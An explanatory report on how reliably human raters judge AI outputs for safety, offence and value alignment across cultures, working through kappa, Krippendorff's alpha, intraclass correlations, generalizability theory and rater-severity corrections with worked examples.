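# How reliable are human judges of AI value alignment across cultures

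## What people are asked to judge, and how their agreement is usually measured

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. No instrument directly measures how well a system does this, so developers and researchers show people a chatbot's answers and ask whether an answer is safe, whether it offends, or which of several answers is best. Developers use these judgments to train the system, to build filters that block harmful output, and to inform decisions about release.

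The same AI answer may strike someone in Delhi as rude and someone in Chicago as harmless, and the person in Chicago may judge it differently a week later. How far a judgment can be trusted therefore depends on who made it, which answers they judged, and where and when they judged them. In this report, a rater is a person who scores or labels an AI system's output. An item is one thing to rate, usually a prompt together with the system's response. A rater pool is the group of people from which an evaluation draws its raters.

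### From a prompt to a verdict

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied how well psychiatrists agree about chatbots' answers to people in distress. They wrote 90 prompts from invented users, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four language models answered every prompt, producing 360 responses. Three psychiatrists practised with the scoring guide for 90 minutes and then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each response. Each scored every response on eight five-point scales, including severity of possible harm, empathy and clarity about the limits of an AI, which gave 8,640 scores in all.

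Developers then normally average the raters' scores, treat the mean as the truth about the response, and use it to train a model or to decide whether one is fit for release.

Other evaluations combine scores differently. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 raters in the US judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater went through a list of possible faults (harm, bias, misinformation, political affiliation, breaches of policy), and a single "yes" made the conversation unsafe for that rater, whereas averaging could have hidden one bad mark among many good ones. The team dropped 19 raters whose work looked careless, for instance because they had hurried or had given every conversation the same label. That left 104 raters for each conversation, while most annotation tasks use three to five. Researchers must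 still decide how many of the 104 have to object before a conversation counts as unsafe overall. Aroyo and colleagues published the full distribution of votes so that others could try different rules.

### The questions raters get

A safety question can be very broad. In another part of the DICES data, raters in India and the US read a conversation and then answered yes, no or unsure to a question about the chatbot's last reply: "do you perceive it to be unsafe overall for any reason?" (The wording comes from *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data.) Questions about offensiveness, toxicity or hate speech are narrower, and researchers often ask them about human-written text.

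Preference questions ask people which answer they prefer, which requires no notion of harm. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four candidate answers to each prompt by personal preference. The prompts were deliberately contentious and the aim was to learn about values, but a ranking doesn't show why someone preferred an answer. People can prefer one because it is longer or sounds more confident. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports a further part of the same exercise, in which participants scored criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Another was to include the relevant Islamic context. Someone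 who favoured the first criterion might well have ranked the four answers in the same order as someone who favoured the second.

Studies rarely ask people to judge values directly. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) came close in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with language models on subjects of their own choosing and score the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The participants then rated their favourite answer on separate attributes, including values and safety. Beforehand, they had also rated how important each attribute was. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Value alignment averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so the participants disagreed even about whether they wanted a chatbot to fit their values.

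Most of the available data are judgments of safety, offence or preference. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched more than a thousand records for safety datasets that report both the demographics and the geographic background of their raters, and found eight. Raters in those eight judged safety, offensiveness, toxicity, hate speech, stereotypes or the severity of harm. PRISM is one of the eight, and even there Saakyan and colleagues used the safety ratings. Such data support only limited conclusions about "value alignment", since a person can dislike an answer but think it safe and find nothing in it that conflicts with their values.

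### Two kinds of verdict

A measurement is reliable if repeating it would give much the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. Similarly, five friends from one university may agree on every response and all miss an insult that readers elsewhere would catch at once. Their high agreement is good evidence of what people like them would say, but little evidence of what anyone else would.

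Measurement specialists call the thing a score describes the "object of measurement". The object is a response in "this response is unsafe" and a model in "model A is better aligned than model B". People easily switch from one to the other because the same ratings can be used for both. For example, Hitzig and colleagues scored single answers against their participants' criteria, then averaged the scores over prompts to compare five models of the GPT-5 family.

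The two verdicts can differ a lot in reliability. For a verdict on a response, the main worry is that other raters would have scored it differently. A verdict on a model also depends on the choice of prompts, since another set might have put model B ahead. But a model's score averages over many responses, so much of the disagreement about single responses cancels out, unless raters disagree about one of the model's habits. Jafari and colleagues found that when rating clarity about the limits of an AI, the psychiatrists disagreed more over GPT-5's responses than over any other model's.

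The agreement statistics below usually measure how much judges agree on individual responses. A reader who uses them to assess a comparison of models can overestimate or underestimate how reliable that comparison is.

### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high by chance. Two raters who each flag one response in twenty at random will agree on about 90% of responses, nearly always because neither flagged the response.

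Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own rate of flagging:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, label two sets of 100 responses as safe or unsafe. About half the responses in the first set are unsafe, and very few in the second are.

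| | Many unsafe responses | Few unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 45 | 1 |
| Only Ana says unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Only Ben says unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Both say safe | 45 | 89 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

In the first set, each rater flags half the responses, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the second set, each rater flags 6%, so chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.11.

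Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, though the low figure is partly justified because the raters agreed on only one of the 11 responses that either of them flagged in the second set. A bigger problem is that kappa becomes unstable. If one response had moved from "both safe" to "both unsafe", observed agreement would have stayed at 90% but kappa would have doubled to 0.23. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, exact agreement on one rating scale was 78.6% and no two scores were more than a point apart, yet kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the scores were in one category. Safety evaluations can have the same problem when unsafe answers are rare, so it makes sense to report raw agreement alongside kappa.

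Cohen's original kappa handles two raters who sort items into categories. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more raters, missing data and numerical scales, on which large disagreements count more than small ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and disagree on four. Together they used fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two labels drawn at random from these twenty would differ 44.2% of the time, and the observers differed 40% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.095. Their agreement on six of the ten items was therefore barely better than chance.

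Alpha can also fall below zero, which means that raters' scores for the same response differ more than two scores picked at random from the full set. Jafari and colleagues obtained −0.203 when psychiatrists rated responses for clarity about the limits of an AI. The psychiatrists used different parts of the scale. One gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while another spread their scores over 3, 4 and 5.

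The usual statistic for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. Over all eight scales, Jafari and colleagues found 0.269 for a single rater, meaning that about 27% of the variation reflected the responses and the rest came from the raters and from error. The figure was 0.525 for the average of all three psychiatrists, because averaging cancels out some of their differences. Because the intraclass correlation is a share, it also drops when the responses hardly differ from one another, even if the raters are no further apart than before.

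The intraclass correlation is a family of statistics. *Intraclass correlations* (1979), a guide to choosing among them, covers six forms. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten and urge researchers to state which one they used. The choice can change the result. For example, if one rater always scores exactly one point below another, some forms give a perfect 1 because the scores rise and fall together. Forms that require absolute agreement, such as the one Jafari and colleagues used, give a lower value.

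### How much agreement is enough

The best-known scale for interpreting kappa comes from the statisticians Landis and Koch (1977). Values below 0 are "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The usual threshold is 0.6, but *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) notes that many texts recommend 0.80. These labels are conventions, and they differ between statistics. An intraclass correlation of 0.269 is "poor" by the guideline Jafari and colleagues follow, while a kappa of the same size would be "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale.

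Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, object to any fixed threshold for acceptable agreement. The convention suited a time when two graduate students labelled a balanced set of texts using detailed guidelines. Most labels now come from crowd workers with very different cultures and training, often on questions that have no agreed answer. Typical agreement is 0.2 to 0.4 for the toxicity of online discussions and 0.3 to 0.5 for tests of user preference. Wong and colleagues would rather compare an agreement figure with the results of repeating the same task, for example with another pool of raters.

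A kappa of 0.3 on a toxicity task does not prove that the raters were careless. Such values are normal, but that doesn't make one rater's verdict on one response any more dependable, which is still a concern for anyone who acts on single verdicts. Training does not guarantee acceptable agreement either. The psychiatrists were specialists with a shared scoring guide, yet single-rater reliability did not exceed 0.30 on any of the eight scales.

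Wong and colleagues point out that a single agreement figure also mixes together the rarity of a category, the difficulty of the items, the clarity of the guidelines and the qualifications of the raters. In Ana and Ben's first set, the ten disagreements split evenly, five each way. If all ten had been responses that Ana flagged and Ben passed, kappa would still be 0.80, although Ana would be the stricter of the two. It would also be 0.80 if the ten responses all dealt with one ambiguous topic, or if Ana had labelled them on a bad day, because the formula takes no account of which items the raters disagreed on or when. And if Ana lives in India and Ben in the US, no statistic computed from their labels can separate individual differences in strictness from cultural ones. That requires several raters from each country and a way to divide the variation in their ratings among its sources.

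## How a rating is divided among its sources

Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, divides the variation in ratings among its sources. It treats a rating as one of many the evaluator would have accepted equally, from other raters, about other prompts, in other countries or on other days. Each type of condition that could have differed, such as rater or prompt, is called a facet. Researchers estimate how much ratings vary along each facet, and can then predict how reliable an average over more raters or prompts would be.

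Checking only whether raters agree can miss a larger source of error. Shavelson and Webb's (1981) review, *Generalizability Theory*, describes a study in which two interviewers each questioned 20 disaster survivors and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. The raters' disagreements about particular survivors added only 0.27, but differences in how the same survivor came across to the two interviewers added 1.82. By the study's figures, doubling the number of raters would have raised reliability from 0.56 to 0.61, while doubling the number of interviewers would have raised it to 0.70.

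### Origins

Psychologists were applying analysis of variance to examination marks by the 1930s. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser turned the idea into a theory in technical reports of 1960 and 1961. According to Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, they reworked the reports into three journal articles, each with a different first author. The first, "Theory of Generalizability", appeared in 1963. Brennan and Liao (2020) note in *Generalizability Theory References* that most researchers nevertheless date the theory from *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, the book that the three published with Harinder Nanda in 1972. Brennan's 2001 textbook is now widely used.

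The older approach, classical test theory, splits a score into a true score and a single error term. Cronbach and his colleagues divided that error among its sources. They also replaced the true score with the universe score, which is the average an object would get over all the raters, items, cultures and occasions the evaluator wants to generalize to. If one evaluator cares about users in the US and another about users everywhere, the same chatbot has two universe scores, and the same ratings may estimate one well and the other poorly. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that the investigator defines what counts as error.

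The founders mostly expected the objects of measurement to be people, such as pupils or patients. In the 1970s Jean Cardinet and colleagues pointed out that the mathematics works equally well for any object, including test questions and teaching methods. Here the objects are AI models.

### Splitting a score

Suppose three raters each score one answer from each of three models, on a scale from 1 to 5.

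| | Ana | Ben | Chitra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Ana gave model B a 1, two points below the overall average of 3. Model B is average, so it doesn't explain the low score. Ana generally scores one point below average, and this severity, or tendency to score more harshly than others, accounts for one of the two points. The other point could be because Ana particularly disliked this answer or misread it, but the table cannot show which.

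Each score in the table is the sum of the overall average, a part for the model, a part for the rater and a remainder. A variance component is the variance of one of these parts across all the models and raters that might have been in the table. The components add up to the total variance of single ratings, so they show how much of the variation comes from each source.

### Adding prompts, cultures and occasions

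Real evaluations use many prompts. When every model answers the same ones, the "item" is the prompt, and each response belongs to one combination of model and item. Models and items are then crossed, because every level of one meets every level of the other. This gives three components:

- m: some models get better scores than others over all prompts and raters. This is what the evaluation is trying to measure.
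- i: some prompts lead to worse scores whichever model answers them.
- mi: models do better on different prompts. One might handle medical questions well and political ones badly, while another does the reverse.

Now add raters from several cultures. A rater normally belongs to one culture only, so raters are nested in cultures, which the notation r:c expresses. If all of them rate every response, there are six more components:

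- c: raters from one culture score everything lower on average than raters from another.
- r:c: raters differ in severity from others of their own culture.
- mc: models rank differently in different cultures. This is the component to watch if the question is whether a model that looks best to Americans also looks best to Indians.
- m(r:c): a rater likes a particular model more than compatriots do, for instance because its answers are brief.
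- ic: an item offends in one culture only. A request for jokes about a king might draw low scores in Thailand for any model's answer, and nothing of the kind in Brazil.
- i(r:c): an item bothers one rater in particular. Someone who has lost a relative to suicide may score every answer on that subject harshly.

A seventh source, mic, covers a single model's answer to a single prompt that one culture rates differently from the others. For example, all the models may have answered the request for jokes, but only one mocked the king's religion.

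Finally, raters work on some occasion. The component o means that all scores are higher or lower on one day than on another, and mo means that the models rank differently on different days. Just after an election, raters might punish the model that talks most freely about the candidates. Occasions can also interact with prompts, raters and cultures, but few evaluations could estimate so many components, so the model here leaves those terms in the residual. The residual also contains each rater's reaction to one particular response, and plain carelessness. Altogether, a single score is

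$$X = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_c + \nu_{r:c} + \nu_o + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{mc} + \nu_{m(r:c)} + \nu_{mo} + \nu_{ic} + \nu_{i(r:c)} + \nu_{mic} + \nu_{res}$$

where μ is the overall average and each ν is the shift from one source. The theory assumes that the shifts are uncorrelated and average out to zero. The letter c stands for everything that differs between the rater pools, which may include language and recruitment as well as culture.

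### From components to reliability

Variance components describe single ratings, but evaluators judge a model by its average rating. Averaging over n independent draws divides the variance by n. If raters' severity has a variance of 0.25, for example, the average severity of a panel of five independent raters has a variance of 0.05. Each component shrinks only with the number of conditions it comes from, such as raters or prompts, so adding prompts does not reduce the variance from rater severity.

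How much error is left depends on the verdict. If the aim is to say which model is better, only components that involve m matter, because anything that moves all models up or down together leaves their order alone. What remains of these components is the relative error:

$$\sigma^2_{rel} = \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mc}}{n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{m(r:c)}}{n_c n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mic}}{n_i n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{res}}{n_i n_c n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{n_o}$$

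Here $n_i$ is the number of items, $n_c$ the number of cultures, $n_r$ the number of raters per culture and $n_o$ the number of occasions. Each rater rates each response once, so using more occasions means spreading the same ratings over more days.

If the aim is to say whether a model reaches a pass mark, a harsh panel or a difficult set of prompts does harm too. The absolute error therefore adds the components without m:

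$$\sigma^2_{abs} = \sigma^2_{rel} + \frac{\sigma^2_{i}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{c}}{n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{r:c}}{n_c n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ic}}{n_i n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{i(r:c)}}{n_i n_c n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{o}}{n_o}$$

Each kind of error has its own reliability figure between 0 and 1. The generalizability coefficient is for rankings and comparisons, and the dependability coefficient is for the level of a score:

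$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{rel}} \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{abs}}$$

A G study (for "generalizability") estimates the components from existing ratings. A D study (for "decision") is a calculation that puts those estimates into these formulas for a planned evaluation. The two can have different numbers of items and raters.

Classical test theory gives different predictions because it has only one error term, so it treats all error as shrinking when topics are added. In a teaching example in Brennan (1992), *Generalizability Theory*, people write essays on three topics, two raters score every essay, and the coefficient is 0.74. The classical formula predicts that doubling the topics would raise the coefficient to 0.85. The variance components predict 0.82, since the same two raters would still disagree about the same writers.

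### An invented example

This table uses invented components for scores on a five-point scale. The variance between models, m, is 0.10. The evaluation has 100 prompts and five raters from one culture, who give all their ratings on one occasion.

| Source | Component | Divided by | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models do better on different prompts (mi) | 0.20 | 100 | 0.0020 |
| Cultures rank models differently (mc) | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0200 |
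| Raters favour particular models (m(r:c)) | 0.05 | 5 | 0.0100 |
| A culture reacts to one model's answer to one prompt (mic) | 0.05 | 100 | 0.0005 |
| Models rank differently on different days (mo) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| Residual | 0.80 | 500 | 0.0016 |
| Relative error | | | 0.0441 |
| Prompts differ in difficulty (i) | 0.30 | 100 | 0.0030 |
| Cultures differ in average score (c) | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0200 |
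| Raters differ in severity (r:c) | 0.25 | 5 | 0.0500 |
| Prompts offend in one culture only (ic) | 0.06 | 100 | 0.0006 |
| Prompts bother particular raters (i(r:c)) | 0.20 | 500 | 0.0004 |
| Scores shift from day to day (o) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| Absolute error | | | 0.1281 |

The generalizability coefficient is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.0441) = 0.69, and the dependability coefficient is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.1281) = 0.44.

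Most of the gap between absolute and relative error comes from the five raters. Five people is a small sample, and another five might easily have been stricter or more lenient on average. This adds 0.05 to the absolute error, more than the entire relative error. The culture and the day add another 0.03. None of this affects the ranking, because the same five people in the same country judged every model on the same day.

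A generalizability coefficient of 0.69 means that if someone repeated the evaluation with other prompts, and with five raters from another culture on another day, the two sets of model scores would correlate at about 0.69. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the evaluation ranks two randomly chosen models correctly about 81% of the time. For a pass mark, the square root of the absolute error is more useful. Here it is 0.36, which gives a 95% margin of about plus or minus 0.7 points. A model that scores 3.8 could therefore have a universe score from 3.1 to 4.5, which is too wide a range to determine whether it deserves to pass at 3.5.

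The size of a component is a poor guide to how much error it causes. The residual is 40 times as large as mc, but averaging 500 ratings of each model reduces it to almost nothing. Averaging does not reduce mc when all the ratings come from one culture, so mc ends up contributing more than 12 times as much error as the residual. A researcher who looked only at single ratings, where the residual accounts for 39% of the variance, might wrongly conclude that careless raters were the main problem.

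The figure of 0.69 also depends on the same raters judging every model. If each model had its own panel of five from the same country, differences in rater severity would no longer cancel out, and the generalizability coefficient would drop to 0.51. The same problem can arise whenever someone compares a new model's scores with scores that different raters gave an older model.

The same components can be used to estimate how reliable the ratings of single responses are. Differences between prompts then count as part of what the evaluator wants to measure, because a response to a provocative prompt may really be worse. The variance between responses is m + i + mi, or 0.60. With the same five raters, the generalizability coefficient is 0.63 and the dependability coefficient is 0.58. In this example, the evaluation ranks models slightly more reliably than it ranks responses, but it measures the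 absolute level of a response much more reliably than that of a model.

### Estimating the components

Analysis of variance estimates how much models differ by taking the variance of their average scores and subtracting the part expected from noise. Without the subtraction, the estimate would be too high, because averages of three noisy scores would differ somewhat even if the models were identical. In the table of scores by Ana, Ben and Chitra, the models average 4, 3 and 2, which gives a variance of 1. The residual variance is also 1, so noise should add about 1/3 to the variance of an average of three scores, which leaves 0.67 for the models. The raters' averages have the same spread, so the estimate for rater severity is also 0.67.

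Larger designs work the same way. The researcher calculates a mean square for each source, which measures how far its averages spread, writes down which components each mean square should contain, and solves the equations. This method does not assume that scores are normally distributed, but the simple equations hold only for complete data. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a 2026 study of how test conditions affect safety scores, used it on models crossed with four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software around a model that manages its prompts and tools). Gemini 3 Pro lacked a result on one benchmark, so the researchers dropped that model from the analysis, which left five models.

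Human ratings are rarely complete, since people skip questions or quit halfway. When ratings are missing, most researchers would fit a mixed model, a regression in which every model, prompt, rater and combination has its own random shift. They usually fit it by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which searches for the variances that make the observed ratings most probable, with a correction for estimating the overall average from the same data. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, compared the two methods on 7,200 simulated scores from AI judges (AI models that score output in place of people). On complete data, their estimates agreed to three decimal places. When Kishore deleted 3% of the scores at random, no REML estimate changed by more than 0.001.

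This is only partly reassuring, though, because raters don't drop out at random. If the raters most upset by violent content stop rating it, the remaining scores will make raters look more alike than they are, and a mixed model may not correct this.

### What can go wrong

Many safety ratings are yes or no. If 20% of all potential raters would call a response unsafe, a single vote on it has a variance of 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, however settled the raters' opinions are. Stanford AIMS Lab treats this variance as unavoidable noise in any single vote. It is largest when opinion is evenly split, and averaging more votes reduces it.

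Rare verdicts cause a harder problem. If raters call 1% of one model's answers unsafe and 3% of another's, the models differ by only 0.02 on the scale of votes, although the second rate is three times the first. A researcher can instead fit the mixed model to the log-odds of an "unsafe" vote, where the gap between 1% and 3% is about as large as the gap between 50% and 75%. But the error formulas above apply to averages of scores, so components on the log-odds scale can't be used in them directly.

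Scores bunched at the top of a scale have a similar effect. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports coefficients for a design in which every judge scored every model, and takes 0.80 as adequate for decisions about individual models. Only one dimension, safety calibration, fell short, at 0.60. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on it, so the coefficient was low even though the judges disagreed little.

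The formulas also assume that the steps on a 1-to-5 scale are equal, so that going from 1 to 2 means as much as going from 4 to 5. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, this is usually defensible with five or more fairly evenly spaced categories. The alternative is a model that treats the quality being rated as continuous and uses cut points to divide it into categories. In such a model, a rater who rarely gives a 5 has a high top cut point. Kishore recommends checking the results against this kind of model when many scores are at either end of the scale.

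An estimate of a variance can be negative, even though a variance itself can't. If the three models in the small table had averaged 3.3, 3.0 and 2.7 with the same residual, the variance of their averages would be 0.09, and subtracting 0.33 for noise would leave −0.24. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a slide set from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, notes that researchers often set such estimates to zero. Shavelson and Webb consider this reasonable but point out that it biases the results. They find Bayesian methods attractive because these rule out negative values. A negative estimate usually means that the component is small or that there are too few data to tell.

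There is usually too little data to estimate precisely how much ratings vary by culture. With two countries, the 95% interval for the variance runs from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times the estimate, even before allowing for error in the countries' own averages. With eight countries, it runs from a little under half the estimate to about four times the estimate. In simulations that Shavelson and Webb review, stable estimates likewise needed at least eight levels of each facet. In Kishore's simulated data, a severity component based on three AI judges was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

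The mc component is easier to estimate than c because each model adds another comparison between countries. Ten models rated in two countries give nine independent comparisons, but all nine involve the same two countries, so they provide little information about a third.

When the data come from only one culture, the culture components are counted as part of the others. Suppose the researcher in the invented example estimated reliability from that evaluation's own data, collected in one country on one day. Any preference specific to that country or that day would look like a lasting difference between models. The researcher would put the variance between models at 0.13 instead of 0.10 and the relative error at 0.014 instead of 0.044, and would report a coefficient of 0.90. That figure would be correct for a claim about that country on that day, but for the broader claim the coefficient is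 still 0.69. Lee and Harris similarly warn that ordinary reliability figures from a single test session tend to be too high because they leave out variation between occasions.

Other sources can't be separated because of who rates what. If each rater scores each response only once, a real objection to a response can't be distinguished from a lapse of attention unless the same person rates it again. Nesting has similar effects. Nesting raters in cultures, so that each rater belongs to only one, is mostly harmless because nobody needs to know how a rater would score if they came from another culture. Giving each rater a separate batch of prompts loses more information, because a low score may then mean either that anyone would dislike answers to that prompt or that this rater dislikes the subject.

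Brennan recommends a fully crossed design for the G study, with many levels of each facet, because its variance components can also predict the reliability of nested designs, while those from a nested study can't predict the reliability of a crossed one. The evaluation itself can still be more reliable with a nested design. In Brennan's essay example, giving each of the three topics its own pair of raters raises the coefficient slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76, because there are six raters instead of two.

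The theory also treats raters and prompts as random samples, which they almost never are. The psychologist Jane Loevinger objected in 1965 that experts choose test questions, and that nobody could list the population the questions supposedly come from. Shavelson and Webb suggest requiring only that the questions in use be exchangeable with others that might have taken their place. On this view, prompts written to provoke a chatbot can represent other provocative prompts, but hardly everyday requests.

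The method also cannot detect a bias that everyone shares, as when the five university friends all miss the same insult. Kishore gave all the simulated AI judges a bias toward long answers. Because they shared this bias, the analysis counted part of the effect of length as a real difference in quality, and the coefficients went up.

### What researchers have estimated so far

No published study appears to have estimated rater, item, culture and occasion components together for ratings of AI output. Existing studies cover some of these facets, or different ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses D studies to plan evaluations by AI judges, with items, prompt wordings and repeated runs as facets. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compares two human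 raters with seven AI judges, but they scored essays written by 30 people, not AI output.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* comes closest to measuring how well a safety evaluation ranks models. It reports a generalizability coefficient of 0.25, which means the error variance was about three times the variance between models. The main reason was that models did well on some benchmarks and badly on others, an interaction that made up 59% of the total random variance. But with only five models, the 95% interval for the coefficient ran from 0 to 0.88, so the true value could be anything from useless to very good. The researchers concluded that their data did not support using one overall safety score to decide on deployment. They did not study raters or cultures, so the result does not show how much variance either would have added.

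Existing human ratings could support part of this analysis. In Jafari and colleagues' study, every psychiatrist rated every model's response to every prompt, so their scores would yield separate components for models, prompts, raters and each pair of these. But the study has no culture facet, and each psychiatrist rated each response only once. The India and US ratings in DICES have a culture facet, but with only two levels. PRISM covers many more countries, but its participants chose their own subjects, which makes it difficult to distinguish a hard prompt from a rater's dislike of the subject. A full G study would need raters in at least eight or so countries to score the same responses from the same models and later rescore some of them.

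## How individual raters differ

Raters can score the same answer differently for several reasons. Ana may be severe and score everything a point lower than her colleagues do. Ben may avoid the ends of the scale, giving 2s and 4s where others give 1s and 5s, a habit psychometricians call centrality. Chitra may object to jokes about illness and little else, and Dev may be clicking without reading the answers.

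Averaging deals with some of these much better than others. The table assumes that every rater scores every model.

| | Ranking of models | Pass mark | What averaging does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | No effect | All models score too low or too high | More raters reduce the error, but more prompts don't |
| Centrality | Gaps shrink, but the order usually survives | Good models score too low and bad ones too high | More raters balance out one person's habit, but not a habit that most raters share |
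| Taste in subjects | No effect | Small shift for all models | More raters and more prompts both help |
| Taste in a model's style | Can change the order | Shifts that model's score | Only more raters help |
| Random clicking | Gaps shrink and noise increases | Scores move toward the middle of the scale | Removes the noise but not the shift |

Centrality has no separate variance component, because the formulas in the previous section assume that a severe or lenient rater shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose Ben halves every score's distance from the middle of the scale. He gives 3.9 to a model that others score at 4.8, and 2.5 to one that they score at 2. The formulas treat this as if he disliked the better model and favoured the worse one, so it is counted in m(r:c), the component for raters who favour particular models.

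Random clicking distorts results most when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose attentive raters flag 2% of one model's answers as unsafe and 4% of another's, but one rater in ten picks yes or no at random. The observed rates will be about 6.8% and 8.6%, however many raters take part. A developer who tolerates at most 5% would reject both models, although both would have passed if every rater had been attentive.

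If different raters score different models, severity affects the ranking too, as in the previous section's invented example.

### Correcting for severity

When panels differ, an analyst can estimate how severe each rater is and adjust the scores. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which J. M. Linacre set out in a 1989 doctoral thesis. It belongs to item response theory, a family of models that testing organisations use to estimate ability from answers to questions of unequal difficulty. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

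$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater j gives output n a score of k rather than the score just below it. On the right, θ is the quality of the output, ρ is the rater's severity, and δ is the difficulty of the criterion (an "item" in the Rasch literature), such as coherence or accuracy. The last term, τ, is a threshold for the step from one score to the next.

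Suppose an output has a quality of 1, and the difficulty and the threshold between 3 and 4 are both zero. A rater of average severity, which is also zero, has log-odds of 1 of giving a 4 rather than a 3, so the 4 is 2.7 times as likely. A rater with a severity of 1 has log-odds of 0 and is equally likely to give either score.

Because each rater has their own thresholds, the model can also detect centrality, the tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. On a 7-point scale, a rater with this tendency readily gives a 2 instead of a 1 but is very reluctant to give a 7 instead of a 6, so their thresholds lie far apart. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds.

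All this requires overlap between raters. If Ana scores only model A and Ben scores only model B, no calculation can determine whether Ana is harsh or model A is bad unless someone else scores both models.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the model on 6,312 ratings covering 639 articles, taken from OpenAI's research on summarising news. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries on 7-point scales for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, so they were judging quality rather than safety or values. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models, but also human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. Where two raters had scored the same summary, their agreement ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

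Most of the raters had severities near zero. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe ones, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale far more than anyone else.

The correction changed the ranking. By raw averages, T5 was the best language model, followed by a model trained on summaries from the same news source and then a model trained on human feedback. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and even the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that severe raters, including Rater 10, had scored the model that was originally third.

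Severity probably does not account for all of this. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they took on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's average by about the same amount. A simpler model with no rater terms had already moved the human-feedback model from third place to second, which suggests part of the change came from replacing raw averages with a different scale. The analysts also fitted the model to each source separately, because they could not estimate a joint version, and they do not explain how they made the 19 sets of results comparable. They call the work a proof of concept, which seems right, because it shows that a ranking can depend on how analysts treat raters but not which ranking is correct.

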